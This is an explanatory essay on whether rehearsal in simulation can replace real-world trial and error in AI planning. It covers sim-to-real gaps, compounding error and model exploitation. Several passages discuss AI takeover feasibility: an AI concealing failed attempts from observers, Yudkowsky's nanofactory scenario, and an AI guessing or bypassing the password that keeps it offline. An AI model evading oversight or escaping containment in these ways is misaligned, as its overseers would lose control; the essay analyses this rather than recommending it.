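# Whether rehearsal in simulation can replace real-world trial and error in AI planning

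## The question and the terms

Rehearsal in simulation means trying out a plan in a stand-in for the real setting before carrying it out. Shipbuilders tow model ships through tanks, pilots train in flight simulators, and robotics laboratories train many of their robots in software first. People disagree about how much real trial and error this can replace, most sharply when it comes to future artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than any person. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a system could understand an unfamiliar domain well enough to succeed in it on the first try. *Contra EY*, an essay on the same forum, predicts that any major new technology will need a long period of trial and error by people. If so, people would have many chances to notice a dangerous plan and stop it.

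The idea that thinking is a kind of rehearsal is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and tries out alternatives there before it acts. A designer can therefore work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building a series of bridges to test. Craik divided the process into three steps: translate the outside world into symbols, reason from those symbols to others, then translate the result back into the world. The model need not look like the original. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys and levers that combined oscillations the way tides do. Rehearsal ends with the second step, and any errors in it show up in the third.

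### The terms

Suppose two people have to get a sofa up a narrow stairwell to a third-floor flat. The caretaker dislikes scraped walls and will forbid another try if he sees the first go wrong, so they want to work out the route beforehand.

A *simulator* is any stand-in for the real setting in which someone can try a plan, whether software, a learned model, a game or a physical replica. The movers' simulator is a scale drawing of the stairwell, with a paper cut-out of the sofa to slide over it. A *world model* is an agent's own predictor of what follows from an action in a given state. Each mover uses one to predict, without the drawing, that tilting the sofa at a certain point will swing its far end towards the wall.

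Researchers use both terms loosely. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a world model much as above, as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The team defines one as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing power, which implies that every world model leaves something out. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) treats "simulator" and "world model" as the same thing. The distinction is useful because the movers could have an accurate drawing and still misread it.

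A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Push until the back touches the wall, then stand the sofa on end" is a policy because the action depends on what happens, whereas "Turn left at the landing, then lift" is a fixed plan. The lower mover cannot see the top of the sofa and has to act on a belief about where it is. Robots also have to act on beliefs, so *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a rule that leads from beliefs about the state to actions.

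A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted steps in which each prediction starts from the one before. The movers predict where the sofa will be at the first landing, then predict the turn from that position. If the first prediction is off by three centimetres, the second starts with that error, so accuracy over one step is weak evidence of accuracy over a whole plan. Chu and colleagues treat one-step prediction and multi-step rollout as separate levels of capability, with revising the model when its predictions fail as a third level above them.

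The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a plan or policy performs in the simulator and how it performs in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the "performance gap" and define it for a given policy as |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the total reward the policy can expect to collect, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. If the movers score 1 for a delivered sofa and 0 for a stuck one, and their method succeeds nine times in ten on paper but three times in ten on the stairs, the gap is 0.6.

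By this formula, a method that fails nine times in ten in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. A small gap therefore shows that the simulator predicted the method's performance accurately, but the method may still be bad. The gap also depends on the policy being tested. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the "reality gap", the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, because a policy that is robust to that mismatch can still transfer well. For example, a crude drawing is good enough for planning a route with half a metre to spare, but an otherwise accurate drawing with one wrong corner can ruin a route that depends on that corner.

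A *probe* is a small real-world action meant mainly to learn how the world responds. The movers might carry a cardboard tube as long as the sofa up to the first landing to see whether it clears the turn. The *first attempt* is the first full execution of the plan, in this case with the real sofa. A *visible failure* is a failed real attempt that others notice in time to respond, as when the sofa jams, the caretaker comes out, and the movers get no second try. If the sofa jams while the caretaker is at lunch and the movers back it out before he returns, the attempt has failed, but it is not a visible failure.

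### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that rehearsal can substitute for trial and error can mean three things. *Replacement*, the strongest, means that rehearsal removes the need for any real attempt before the one that counts, so movers who have planned with a drawing get the sofa upstairs the first time. *Reduction* means that some real attempts are still needed, but fewer, perhaps two instead of ten. *Concealment* means that rehearsal removes only the attempts that others would see. The movers use the drawing to plan the turn outside the caretaker's door, but still use trial and error on the third floor, where nobody is watching.

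Most of the impressive evidence is about reducing real-world trial and error rather than replacing it. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* cites figures that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, gave in 2021: 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, or a thousand simulated miles for every real one. The ratio suggests that simulation spares Waymo a lot of driving, although it doesn't show how many real miles the company would have needed otherwise. The real miles also gave Waymo a record of actual traffic for checking and correcting the simulator, which simulated miles could not provide.

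Robotics has a similar pattern. Aljalbout and colleagues describe drone-racing policies that transferred from simulation and beat human champions. But the last two of the six steps in their general recipe for such transfer are to evaluate the policy in the real environment, then to adjust the simulator to the results and retrain. A robot that succeeds after several rounds of this has made real-world attempts, even if it did all its training in simulation.

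These savings don't mean that real trials can be cut to zero, because real trials serve two purposes. They give practice in a setting whose workings are already known, and they reveal workings that nobody yet knows. A simulator can supply almost any amount of practice. It can also reveal consequences of what its builders put into it, but it cannot supply facts about the real setting that were missing from both their knowledge and their data. When rehearsal cuts ten thousand trials to ten, the trials saved may all have been practice, and the last ten may be needed for discovery.

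A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* uses pinball as an example. A person needs thousands of games to master a particular table. A much better reasoner could master it in a few, provided that the ball crossed the whole surface at several speeds and angles while a camera recorded it, because the recording would show the worn bumpers and uneven patches. With only a photograph of the table, the commenter argues, no amount of intelligence would be enough. The essay's author replies that practical experience is useful only for what it reveals about the structure of the environment, so sensors that measured the table would make playing unnecessary. The two positions are close because both accept that the reasoner needs information about the particular table. The author would get it from measurements instead of attempts, but that still requires access to the table or to somebody's record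 of it.

Rehearsal can sometimes replace real-world trials because the necessary observations already exist. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, includes the example of Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory accounted for a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, and those observations were available before astronomers tested the new theory at the eclipse of 1919. A careful reasoner could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. The example is fair, but it depends on measurements astronomers had already made, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even very intelligent reasoners must occasionally wait for experimental results. The main disagreement is over how often existing observations are enough for a new plan, and savings in practice time do not settle it.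 The relevant evidence is the success rate of first real-world attempts among all plans that passed rehearsal, including those that received no attention.

Concealment needs different evidence again, because it depends on the observers as well as the number of attempts. Reducing a hundred attempts to one doesn't help if the caretaker sees that one. An agent could also make a hundred real attempts without a visible failure if each looked like ordinary activity. A commenter on *Contra EY* suggests that the need for secrecy might be a big constraint on an AI's trial and error, which matters for arguments about AI takeover plans.

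### Four sources of failure

Suppose the movers have found a route that works on paper. Craik warned that any working model must break down somewhere, because it either has properties that the original lacks or is missing some that the original has. A plan that worked in rehearsal can fail in the world for four main reasons, which call for different remedies.

The simplest error is a *wrong parameter*, where the simulator includes the right quantity but gives it the wrong value. The movers, for example, wrote down 82 centimetres for a doorway that is 80 centimetres wide. In robotics the wrong value is usually for friction, mass or inertia, and Aljalbout and colleagues give overshooting or undershooting a target as the typical symptom. Better measurement corrects the error, though some values drift with time and need measuring again.

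A *missing cause* is something that affects the real system but has no counterpart in the simulator, so there is no value to correct. Engineers call this unmodeled dynamics. The movers' drawing, for example, leaves out weight. On the stairs, the lower mover carries most of the load and loses their grip at the second landing, which more careful measuring would not have predicted. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, heat and battery behaviour among the effects that robot simulators tend to omit. A battery's voltage drops under load, for example, and the motors then deliver less force than they did when the policy was trained in simulation. Understanding AI explains why such omissions are hard to prevent, using the example of fuel that sloshes in a rocket's tank and pushes the rocket off course. An engineer who knows about sloshing can add it to the simulator, but could also have designed the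 first prototype to avoid it, so the dangerous omissions are the effects nobody has thought of.

A judge can often tell a wrong parameter value from a missing cause after the event by checking whether any plausible setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces what happened. If one does, a wrong value is the likely explanation; otherwise, the simulator is missing something. The test is imperfect because a simulator with enough adjustable parameters can imitate the effect of a missing cause by distorting the others, and its predictions will then be wrong again when conditions change.

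*People who react* deserve separate treatment because the plan itself can change their behaviour, even though a simulator that omits them is also missing a cause. If the caretaker sees dust sheets in the hall, he may lock the front door, which even a complete record of his past behaviour would not have shown. Robot simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with preset movements, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, and a policy can learn to exploit those simplifications.

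Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that some of the relevant data cannot be simulated because it consists of choices people have not yet made. His example is the board game Twilight Imperium. He prepares for weeks, but reports that by about the fifth minute of a twelve-hour game, his forecast of how it will go is nearly worthless. One player's experience is weak evidence, and Reed calls this part of his argument speculative. A plan also does not need an exact forecast if it works against everything people are likely to do. But the planner would still need to know the likely reactions, and a simulation cannot supply that information.

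The last source is *model exploitation*, in which a search selects the model's mistakes. Suppose that no route up the stairs works, and that checking a route against the drawing rejects a bad one 99 times in 100. If the movers test one route, the chance of a false pass is 1 per cent. If they test 200 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad route passes is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, and they will choose a route that passes. The drawing is as accurate as before, but a larger search is more likely to find one of its errors. Aljalbout and colleagues observe the same problem in robots, whose policies can score very well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies.

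Exploitation needs an error to work on, so it usually appears together with one of the other three sources. The sign of it is a simulator that predicts well for ordinary plans but badly for the plan ranked highest. The movers could check for it by having someone else remeasure and redraw the stairwell, then trying only the winning route on the new drawing. The route will probably fail there if it first passed because of a measuring mistake, but it will pass again if it first passed because both drawings leave out the sofa's weight.

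## Whether the plan's setting can be modelled at all

Rehearsing a plan in simulation requires the facts of the particular case and enough computing power to work out what follows from them under the laws that govern the setting. Movers planning how to turn a sofa on a landing need little computing power, because the geometry is simple, but they have to measure the doorway. In other settings, physicists may know the laws exactly but lack the computing power to apply them, or the computation may be easy but the facts missing.

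### The cost of computing from known laws

The *band gap* of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It helps determine the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs, so engineers would like to know it for materials that nobody has made yet. In principle, the band gap can be calculated from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. A fair test of simulation is therefore whether a computer can find the band gap of any new crystal to within 1 per cent, given the crystal's structure.

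Solving the exact equation is infeasible. Because electrons repel one another, a calculation cannot treat them one at a time and has to store a number for every joint arrangement. On a very coarse grid, with 10 points along each dimension, one electron has 10^3 possible positions and N electrons have 10^(3N) joint arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, so storing its state takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

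Physicists therefore approximate. *Density functional theory* (DFT) works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their joint arrangements, at the price of an approximate term for part of their interaction. The simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas. A more accurate method called *GW* usually starts from a DFT result and corrects the energy of each electron for the way the others screen its charge. The running time of LDA typically grows as N^3, and that of conventional GW as N^4. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and both methods have the same constant factor, the times are:

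| Electrons | LDA | Conventional GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The last figure no longer describes what physicists can do. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran GW on silicon clusters of up to 35,144 electrons in minutes, using about 1,000 graphics processors. By the N^4 rule, the largest cluster would have taken the 128-core machine almost three million years, and the extra hardware explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from the algorithm, which replaces the full set of electron states with random mixtures of them and averages over many samples. Larger clusters do not need more samples for the same precision, so computing time grows only slightly faster than N. Other groups have reduced the computation without random sampling. *Low-scaling GW calculations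 of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowest steps from N^4 to N^2 or better, with a method that already saves time on systems of fewer than 100 atoms.

Thomas and colleagues report a precision of better than 0.03 electronvolts (eV), but that figure measures the noise from random sampling, not the distance from the true gap. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared calculations with laboratory measurements. LDA underestimated gaps by about 50 per cent. On the 94 materials for which every other method had a result, the average error was 0.58 eV for the better of two leading DFT methods, 0.46 eV for a less computationally demanding one-shot version of GW, and 0.29 eV for the most elaborate version of GW. Errors have been lower on smaller test sets, such as the average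 of 0.15 eV on 26 materials cited in *Precision benchmarks for solids* (2024). But 1 per cent accuracy would require an error of at most 0.055 eV for diamond, which has a gap of 5.5 eV, and even less for the many useful materials with much smaller gaps.

More computation does not reliably help either. One-shot GW benefits from two errors that happen to cancel: LDA overstates how strongly the electrons screen one another, and the usual way of calculating W understates it. Physicists can remove the LDA error by repeating the correction until the answer settles. When Großmann and colleagues did this, the average error roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.60 eV, because nothing offset the error in W any more. Their most elaborate version also corrects W, and it gives 5.64 eV for diamond, close to the measured gap. But it leaves out crystal vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and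 it comes close only because another error nearly makes up for the omission. In copper chloride, where vibrations matter little, the same method gives 2.84 eV against a measured 3.4, so anyone who had checked the simulator only on diamond would have trusted it too much.

Sometimes, though, the simulation is right and the experiment is wrong. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07 eV, but the measurement in their data set was 4.8 eV. They then found two older measurements close to theirs, and signs that the surface of the 4.8 eV sample was contaminated. A good simulator can therefore help identify a bad real-world trial, although in this case other real-world trials were needed to confirm the error.

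Machine learning has not obviously changed these limits. The recent gains in speed came from better algorithms and graphics processors. Großmann and colleagues note that machine-learned models of materials usually train on DFT results, which raises doubts about their reliability, and suggest retraining them on a small set of more accurate calculations. The retrained models could make predictions of GW quality with very little computation, but they would tend to reproduce GW's errors as well. Training on measurements would avoid this, but the collection Großmann and colleagues used covers only 472 materials, and they suspect that some of its values are wrong. The best version of GW also still requires a lot of computation. They attempted it only on crystals with six atoms or fewer in the repeating unit, and obtained results for 101 of 171.

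An error of 0.3 eV is still small enough for *screening*, in which researchers use fast simulations to discard most of a long list of candidate materials, then make and test the few that remain. In the previous section's terms, screening reduces real-world trial and error but does not replace it. It works because a wrong prediction results in one failed sample, and researchers can tolerate several failures.

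### Hard problems and easy designs

In the comments on *Contra EY*, anonymousaisafety argues more generally that anyone who expects an AI to skip experiments by simulating the world is assuming that a computer can simulate physical systems perfectly and in a reasonable time. The commenter doubts both assumptions but puts more weight on the one about time. For many problems, every known exact method can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and a twenty-first city multiplies that by 20, so a faster computer can handle only a few more cities.

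Practical programs produce good answers rather than the best one. The commenter's example, from 2022, is a circuit calculation that Nvidia reported cutting from three hours to three seconds with machine learning, at 94 per cent accuracy. This helps greatly in day-to-day design, but an engineer would still run the slow simulation before sending a board to the factory, where a mistake means weeks or months of delay. Even the slow simulation can miss an unexpected radio-frequency effect. The commenter concludes that AI will find "astonishingly efficient, reasonably good solutions" but will never remove the need for experiments.

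Several replies accept the mathematics but deny that it applies, because results about exponential difficulty usually concern the worst case, which a planner does not have to take on. It can pick designs that are easy to reason about, avoid proteins whose shape is hard to predict, or build something from many simple parts instead of a single complicated one. It can also leave a margin. If the energy needed to break a certain chemical bond varies by 5 per cent for reasons too complicated to calculate, a machine that applies 10 per cent more than the usual energy will still break it. Engineers routinely leave such margins. If they can make a footbridge several times stronger than it needs to be, they don't have to calculate the exact load at which it would collapse.

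Another reply is to add backup plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works with probability 0.94. The whole plan works with probability 0.94^10, or about 54 per cent. If every step has a backup that is equally good and fails independently, each step works with probability 1 − 0.06^2 = 0.9964, and the whole plan works about 96 per cent of the time. But if the planner tested both versions of a step in the same simulator, their failures may not be independent, because an error in the simulator can make both fail. The backup then adds much less than calculated.

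The counter-reply is that there may be no easy design that works. One commenter notes that chemists often run even fairly simple reactions in the laboratory to find out what they will produce, and that the search for better nitrogen-fixing catalysts still involves a lot of trial and error. Assigning probabilities to many possible products isn't enough, because a planner who doesn't know which one will result cannot build a machine out of them. Another commenter, who simulates materials for a living, replies that approximations work quite well for many purposes.

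Complexity theory cannot settle this disagreement, because it rules out only a simulator that is exact and fast for everything, which a planner rarely needs. The planner needs a design that achieves the goal and is easy to predict, and it must be able to tell which designs are easy to predict. Both conditions can be met for a bridge. For a kind of machine that nobody has built, there is no record of which predictions hold, so the planner's judgement about which designs are easy to predict is also untested.

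### AlphaFold as a test case

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Calculating the folding from the underlying physics takes an enormous amount of computation, and for decades people cited it as something even a very intelligent machine might be unable to work out. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 beat all earlier methods by learning from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already determined. Yudkowsky, whose takeover scenario *Contra EY* disputes, treats this as a lesson for people who argue from computational difficulty. The point is a good one, because the general problem was as hard as ever, but the cases biologists cared about had regularities that a neural network could learn.

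Those cases were also unusually favourable. Evolution tends to discard proteins that don't fold reliably, and AlphaFold 2 draws on comparisons with related natural sequences. This helps a planner more when the proteins are similar to natural ones than when they are very different. The training data came from decades of laboratory work, so AlphaFold relied on real-world trials that other people had already run. There is no comparable stock of accurate measurements for band gaps, which may partly explain why machine learning has helped less in predicting them.

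*Contra EY* listed several limits of AlphaFold as of 2022. AlphaFold gave one stable structure per protein, although real proteins change shape with conditions such as acidity. It also left out the metals and other small molecules that many proteins need, and some of its predictions were badly wrong. DeepMind has since addressed some of these limits with AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which predicts how proteins fit together with one another, with DNA and with many small molecules. The limits of one year should therefore not be treated as permanent. However, AlphaFold 3 still predicts static structures, and a structure alone doesn't show whether a newly designed protein will do its work inside a living cell, at the right speed and without harming the cell. That still has to be tested in the laboratory. The "nanofactory" in Yudkowsky's scenario would need many such predictions to be right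 together.

### Facts that computation cannot supply

The band gap of a particular lump of silicon depends on its impurities, its temperature and whether its atoms form a regular crystal. Even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation would not give the band gap unless somebody had examined the lump.

A thought experiment from the debate about AI takeover isolates this problem. An employee who chats with an AI for a week also chose the password, ten letters and digits, that keeps the AI off the internet. Can the AI guess the password from the chat on the first try? There are 62^10 possibilities, or about 8 × 10^17, but the AI can do far better than chance. Lists of leaked passwords show which kinds are common, and the chat reveals the employee's language and probably their age. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate after the chat is proportional to its prior probability times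 the probability of the chat if that candidate were the password.

Now suppose the AI learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which a stranger had named before the employee got it. Nothing the employee types is any more likely if the cat was called Biscuit than if it was called Smokey, so the chat doesn't change the probability of any name. If the most popular name belongs to one cat in fifty, the AI's best first guess has a one in fifty chance of being right, and more computing won't improve those odds.

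Instead of guessing, a clever AI might find an old photograph with the cat's name on it, exploit a fault in the lock's software, or look for an employee with a weaker password. These are reasonable ways to avoid depending on the missing fact, similar to choosing designs that are easy to predict, but they replace it with other unknowns that may be easier to find out. Searching for the photograph means collecting information from the world, and the software fault is a fact about that particular lock.

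Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, considers an imagined Chinese attempt to plan an invasion of Taiwan by simulation. The planners would need to know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, whether Taiwan or its allies have weapons that China doesn't know about, how good morale is on both sides, and whether the American public would support intervening. Lee argues that an AI cannot deduce these facts from first principles, and that China cannot stage practice invasions to collect the data. Planners can use wargames to explore what would follow from different assumptions, but not to find out which assumptions are true.

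Some of Lee's questions are harder than others. Troop positions can be known now, and planners with better intelligence from spies and satellites could find many of them without a practice invasion. American opinion after an attack has yet to form and would depend partly on how the attack unfolds, so the planners need a plan that works whichever way opinion goes, though such a plan may not exist.

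His other example is the rocket from the previous section, whose simulator may lack a cause of failure that nobody has thought of. No computer can simulate a whole rocket atom by atom, so the simulator has to leave something out, and choosing what to leave out takes knowledge of how rockets fail. More simulated launches can't make up for a gap in that knowledge, because nobody knew to guard against the missing cause when designing the rocket or to include it in the simulator.

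The argument is strongest for a really new machine. Someone designing a conventional rocket today has decades of accident reports, which list many failures that the first builders discovered by losing rockets. Those reports supply much of the knowledge needed to build a simulator. How far the designer can trust it depends on how closely the new design resembles the old ones, and the designer has to judge that without a launch.

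### Chaos and the lack of shortcuts

In some settings, such as weather, knowing the laws and measuring the facts carefully is still not enough, because small measurement errors grow. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double each day and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches 3.2 degrees. If the initial error is e degrees, the forecast lasts log2(3.2/e) days. An initial error of 0.1 degrees gives five days, and each halving of that error adds one more. A thermometer a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten days, and a thirty-day forecast would need an initial error of about three billionths of a degree.

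Unlike the errors a flawed model adds at every step, this sensitivity belongs to the system itself, so even a perfect simulator wouldn't remove it. The resources needed to predict further ahead soon become absurdly large.

A commenter on *Contra EY* recommends that planners avoid relying on the exact long-run behaviour of a chaotic system unless they can make small corrections. If someone can measure the temperature each morning to within 0.1 degrees and adjust it, the error stays within 0.2 degrees however long the plan runs. A policy that reacts can therefore succeed where a fixed plan would fail. But the corrections require observing and acting throughout, and an agent that wants to stay unnoticed may not be free to do either.

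In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that some systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that even with perfect measurements, there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to work through every step. His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some rules produce patterns so intricate that nobody has found a formula to skip ahead. Wolfram derives irreducibility from a broader principle of his own, which is a conjecture about nature, not a theorem.

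Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find a shortcut. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour, each 64 cells wide, then showed it the first half of new examples and had it predict the rest. It usually got the simple regions right. In the complicated regions its predictions were roughly right at best, and once they went slightly wrong they kept getting worse. This is modest evidence, since the network was small by current standards and Wolfram allows that further training might have brought more sudden improvements. The result fits the pattern in AlphaFold and band gaps, where learned methods do best on cases with regularities to learn.

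A planner can still rehearse in an irreducible system by running the simulation step by step, provided that the computer is faster than the real system. Rehearsal becomes difficult when the computer is slower, or when the planner needs to compare a million plans and each takes a full run. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that someone can predict with little computation. He suggests in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that brains rely on these pockets to jump ahead without simulating every detail. Much of engineering does the same. A designer of gas turbines predicts the pressure in the chamber and ignores the path of each molecule, which works because the designer chose a machine that depends only on the pressure.

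## Searching for a plan inside an imperfect model

Even when a model can capture a setting's regularities, the planner must still find a good plan among a huge number of possible ones, using a model that is wrong in places. Most research on this problem comes from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A *model-free* agent improves its policy directly from real experience, while a *model-based* agent uses real experience to build a world model, then practises inside it.

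### Learning from predicted experience

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) used a model-based method to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to hop forward. The robot first acts and records *transitions*, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward. The researchers then fit a model to these records. They used a set of neural networks that predict the next state and reward from a state and an action, though newer systems may use a video generator or a language model. Next, a learning algorithm improves the policy on rollouts from the model, making actions more likely if they lead to more predicted reward. Finally, the robot acts with the improved policy, producing new transitions, and the cycle repeats.

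In most of this research, including the work on Hopper, the "real" environment is itself software, either a physics simulator or a video game. It counts as real because the agent can learn about it only by acting in it or by studying records of others who did. Success in such an environment shows that an agent can learn from its own model, but a physical robot would add further difficulties.

Practising in the model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience needed. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Janner and colleagues' method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. With the model, the algorithm could update the policy 20 to 40 times per real step, more than model-free methods usually can without becoming unstable.

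### Compounding error

Each prediction in a rollout is the starting point for the next, so errors can build up. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of sending the rollout permanently off the true course. About half of all rollouts will have diverged by step 69, and only 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, will still be on course after 100 steps. If the chance of divergence is 0.1 per cent per step, about 37 per cent will still be on course after 1,000 steps.

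Real models can do worse than this, because the chance of an error may rise as the rollout gets longer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that rollouts tend to become less realistic as they move away from states the agent has seen. Janner and colleagues took 450 steps of real hopping and had their model predict the result of the same actions 1,000 times. The predictions spread further and further apart, and the regular rise and fall of the hop faded.

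A small prediction error may fade if the system tends to return to its course after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses why model-based methods can suffer badly from compounding error in practice, when in standard theory the error grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. That rate is about the best that any method learning from single steps can achieve. When the error grows much faster, it is probably because the one-step error is of a kind the theory does not cover.

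This could happen, for example, with a ball that bounces left or right with equal probability. A model trained to minimize the average squared error will predict that the ball goes straight down the middle. That prediction minimizes the error, but the next one then has to start from a position the ball never reaches.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes predicting the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, which avoids feeding predictions back into the model. The paper reports better choices of action than with a one-step model. But there are many more sequences than single actions to learn about. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million ten-step sequences.

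### The agent that put out fireballs

Compounding error affects every plan, including one chosen at random. Searching for the best plan adds the problem of model exploitation, in which the search favors plans that look better than they are because of the model's mistakes. Traders face the same problem when they test many strategies on past prices and keep the one that did best.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports an example of this in a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

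Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, entirely on the predictions. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and favoured those that survived longest. The controller played the real game only after this training.

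In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters in the model from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Because the model only approximated the game, some unusual movements made it predict events that broke the game's rules. The controller could also access the model's internal state, much as if a player could read the game's memory, which made those movements easier to find.

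Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model more random. It predicts probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At high temperatures, fireballs move erratically and the player sometimes dies for no apparent reason. The table shows the average score and its standard deviation for a controller trained at each temperature.

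| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures gained nothing from their practice, although they had survived almost to the end in the model. At a temperature of 0.10, the model almost always picked the most likely next frame, which never contained a new fireball, so the monsters did not shoot, whatever the controller did. Almost any policy got a perfect score, which left the search no basis for choosing between policies.

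At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less, though its scores in the real game varied much less from one game to the next.

However, Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was the best setting only because they had tested each controller in 100 real games. Anyone choosing by the score in the model would have picked 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real games. An agent with a single real attempt would need some other way to decide how much randomness to add.

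### Why every imperfect model misranks something

This model was small by current standards, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, in one precise sense, even a better model would have the same problem unless it ranked every policy correctly.

As before, let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in the world, and let M(π) be the total that the model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

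J(π) > J(π′) but M(π′) > M(π).

A model is exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round. The theorem applies when the available policies include at least one policy together with every slight variation on it, such as turning left 70.1 per cent of the time instead of 70. The model is then exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the world does, or either the world or the model rates them all the same.

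The proof uses small changes to a policy. For any policy, there is a direction of change that raises the real reward fastest and one that raises the predicted reward fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the predicted reward while lowering the real one, so the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. The paper shows that if the directions are the same throughout the region, the predicted and real rewards must give identical rankings of all policies. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies, or to those that almost always take the same action in a given state, does not help, because these sets also contain slight variations of a policy.

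The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that fully observes the state. It also does not cover a short list of fixed plans. Movers comparing five routes for a sofa may be able to rank all five correctly from a drawing, although the paper found no simple condition that guarantees this.

The theorem proves only that the model ranks some pair of policies wrongly. The two policies may differ by a trivial amount, and the search may never evaluate either of them. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, e, and counts an inversion only if one policy scores higher by more than e in the world and the other scores higher by more than e in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so e = 1 is the reward for one perfect step.

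The size of the possible inversions depends on d, the model's worst one-step error. This is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. No inversion larger than e is possible as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2.

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ is 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps.

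For e = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√d. A worst error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and a worst error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

Greater accuracy helps so little because a longer plan increases both the chance of an error and the amount of reward an error can lose. Over H steps, the chance of an error is roughly H × d, and an early one can lose up to H steps' worth of reward. The model's estimate of a policy's reward can therefore be off by roughly H² × d. In the simpler example of rollouts going off course, a tenfold gain in accuracy extended the rollout tenfold because that example counted only the chance of an error.

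### Why typical plans can do better than the bound

The bound is exact, because the paper gives a case that reaches it. An agent earns 1 per step until it enters a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. In the real world, one action is safe and the other leads to this state with probability d, but the model swaps the two. The model is therefore wrong at every step about which action is safe, the only thing that affects the agent's reward.

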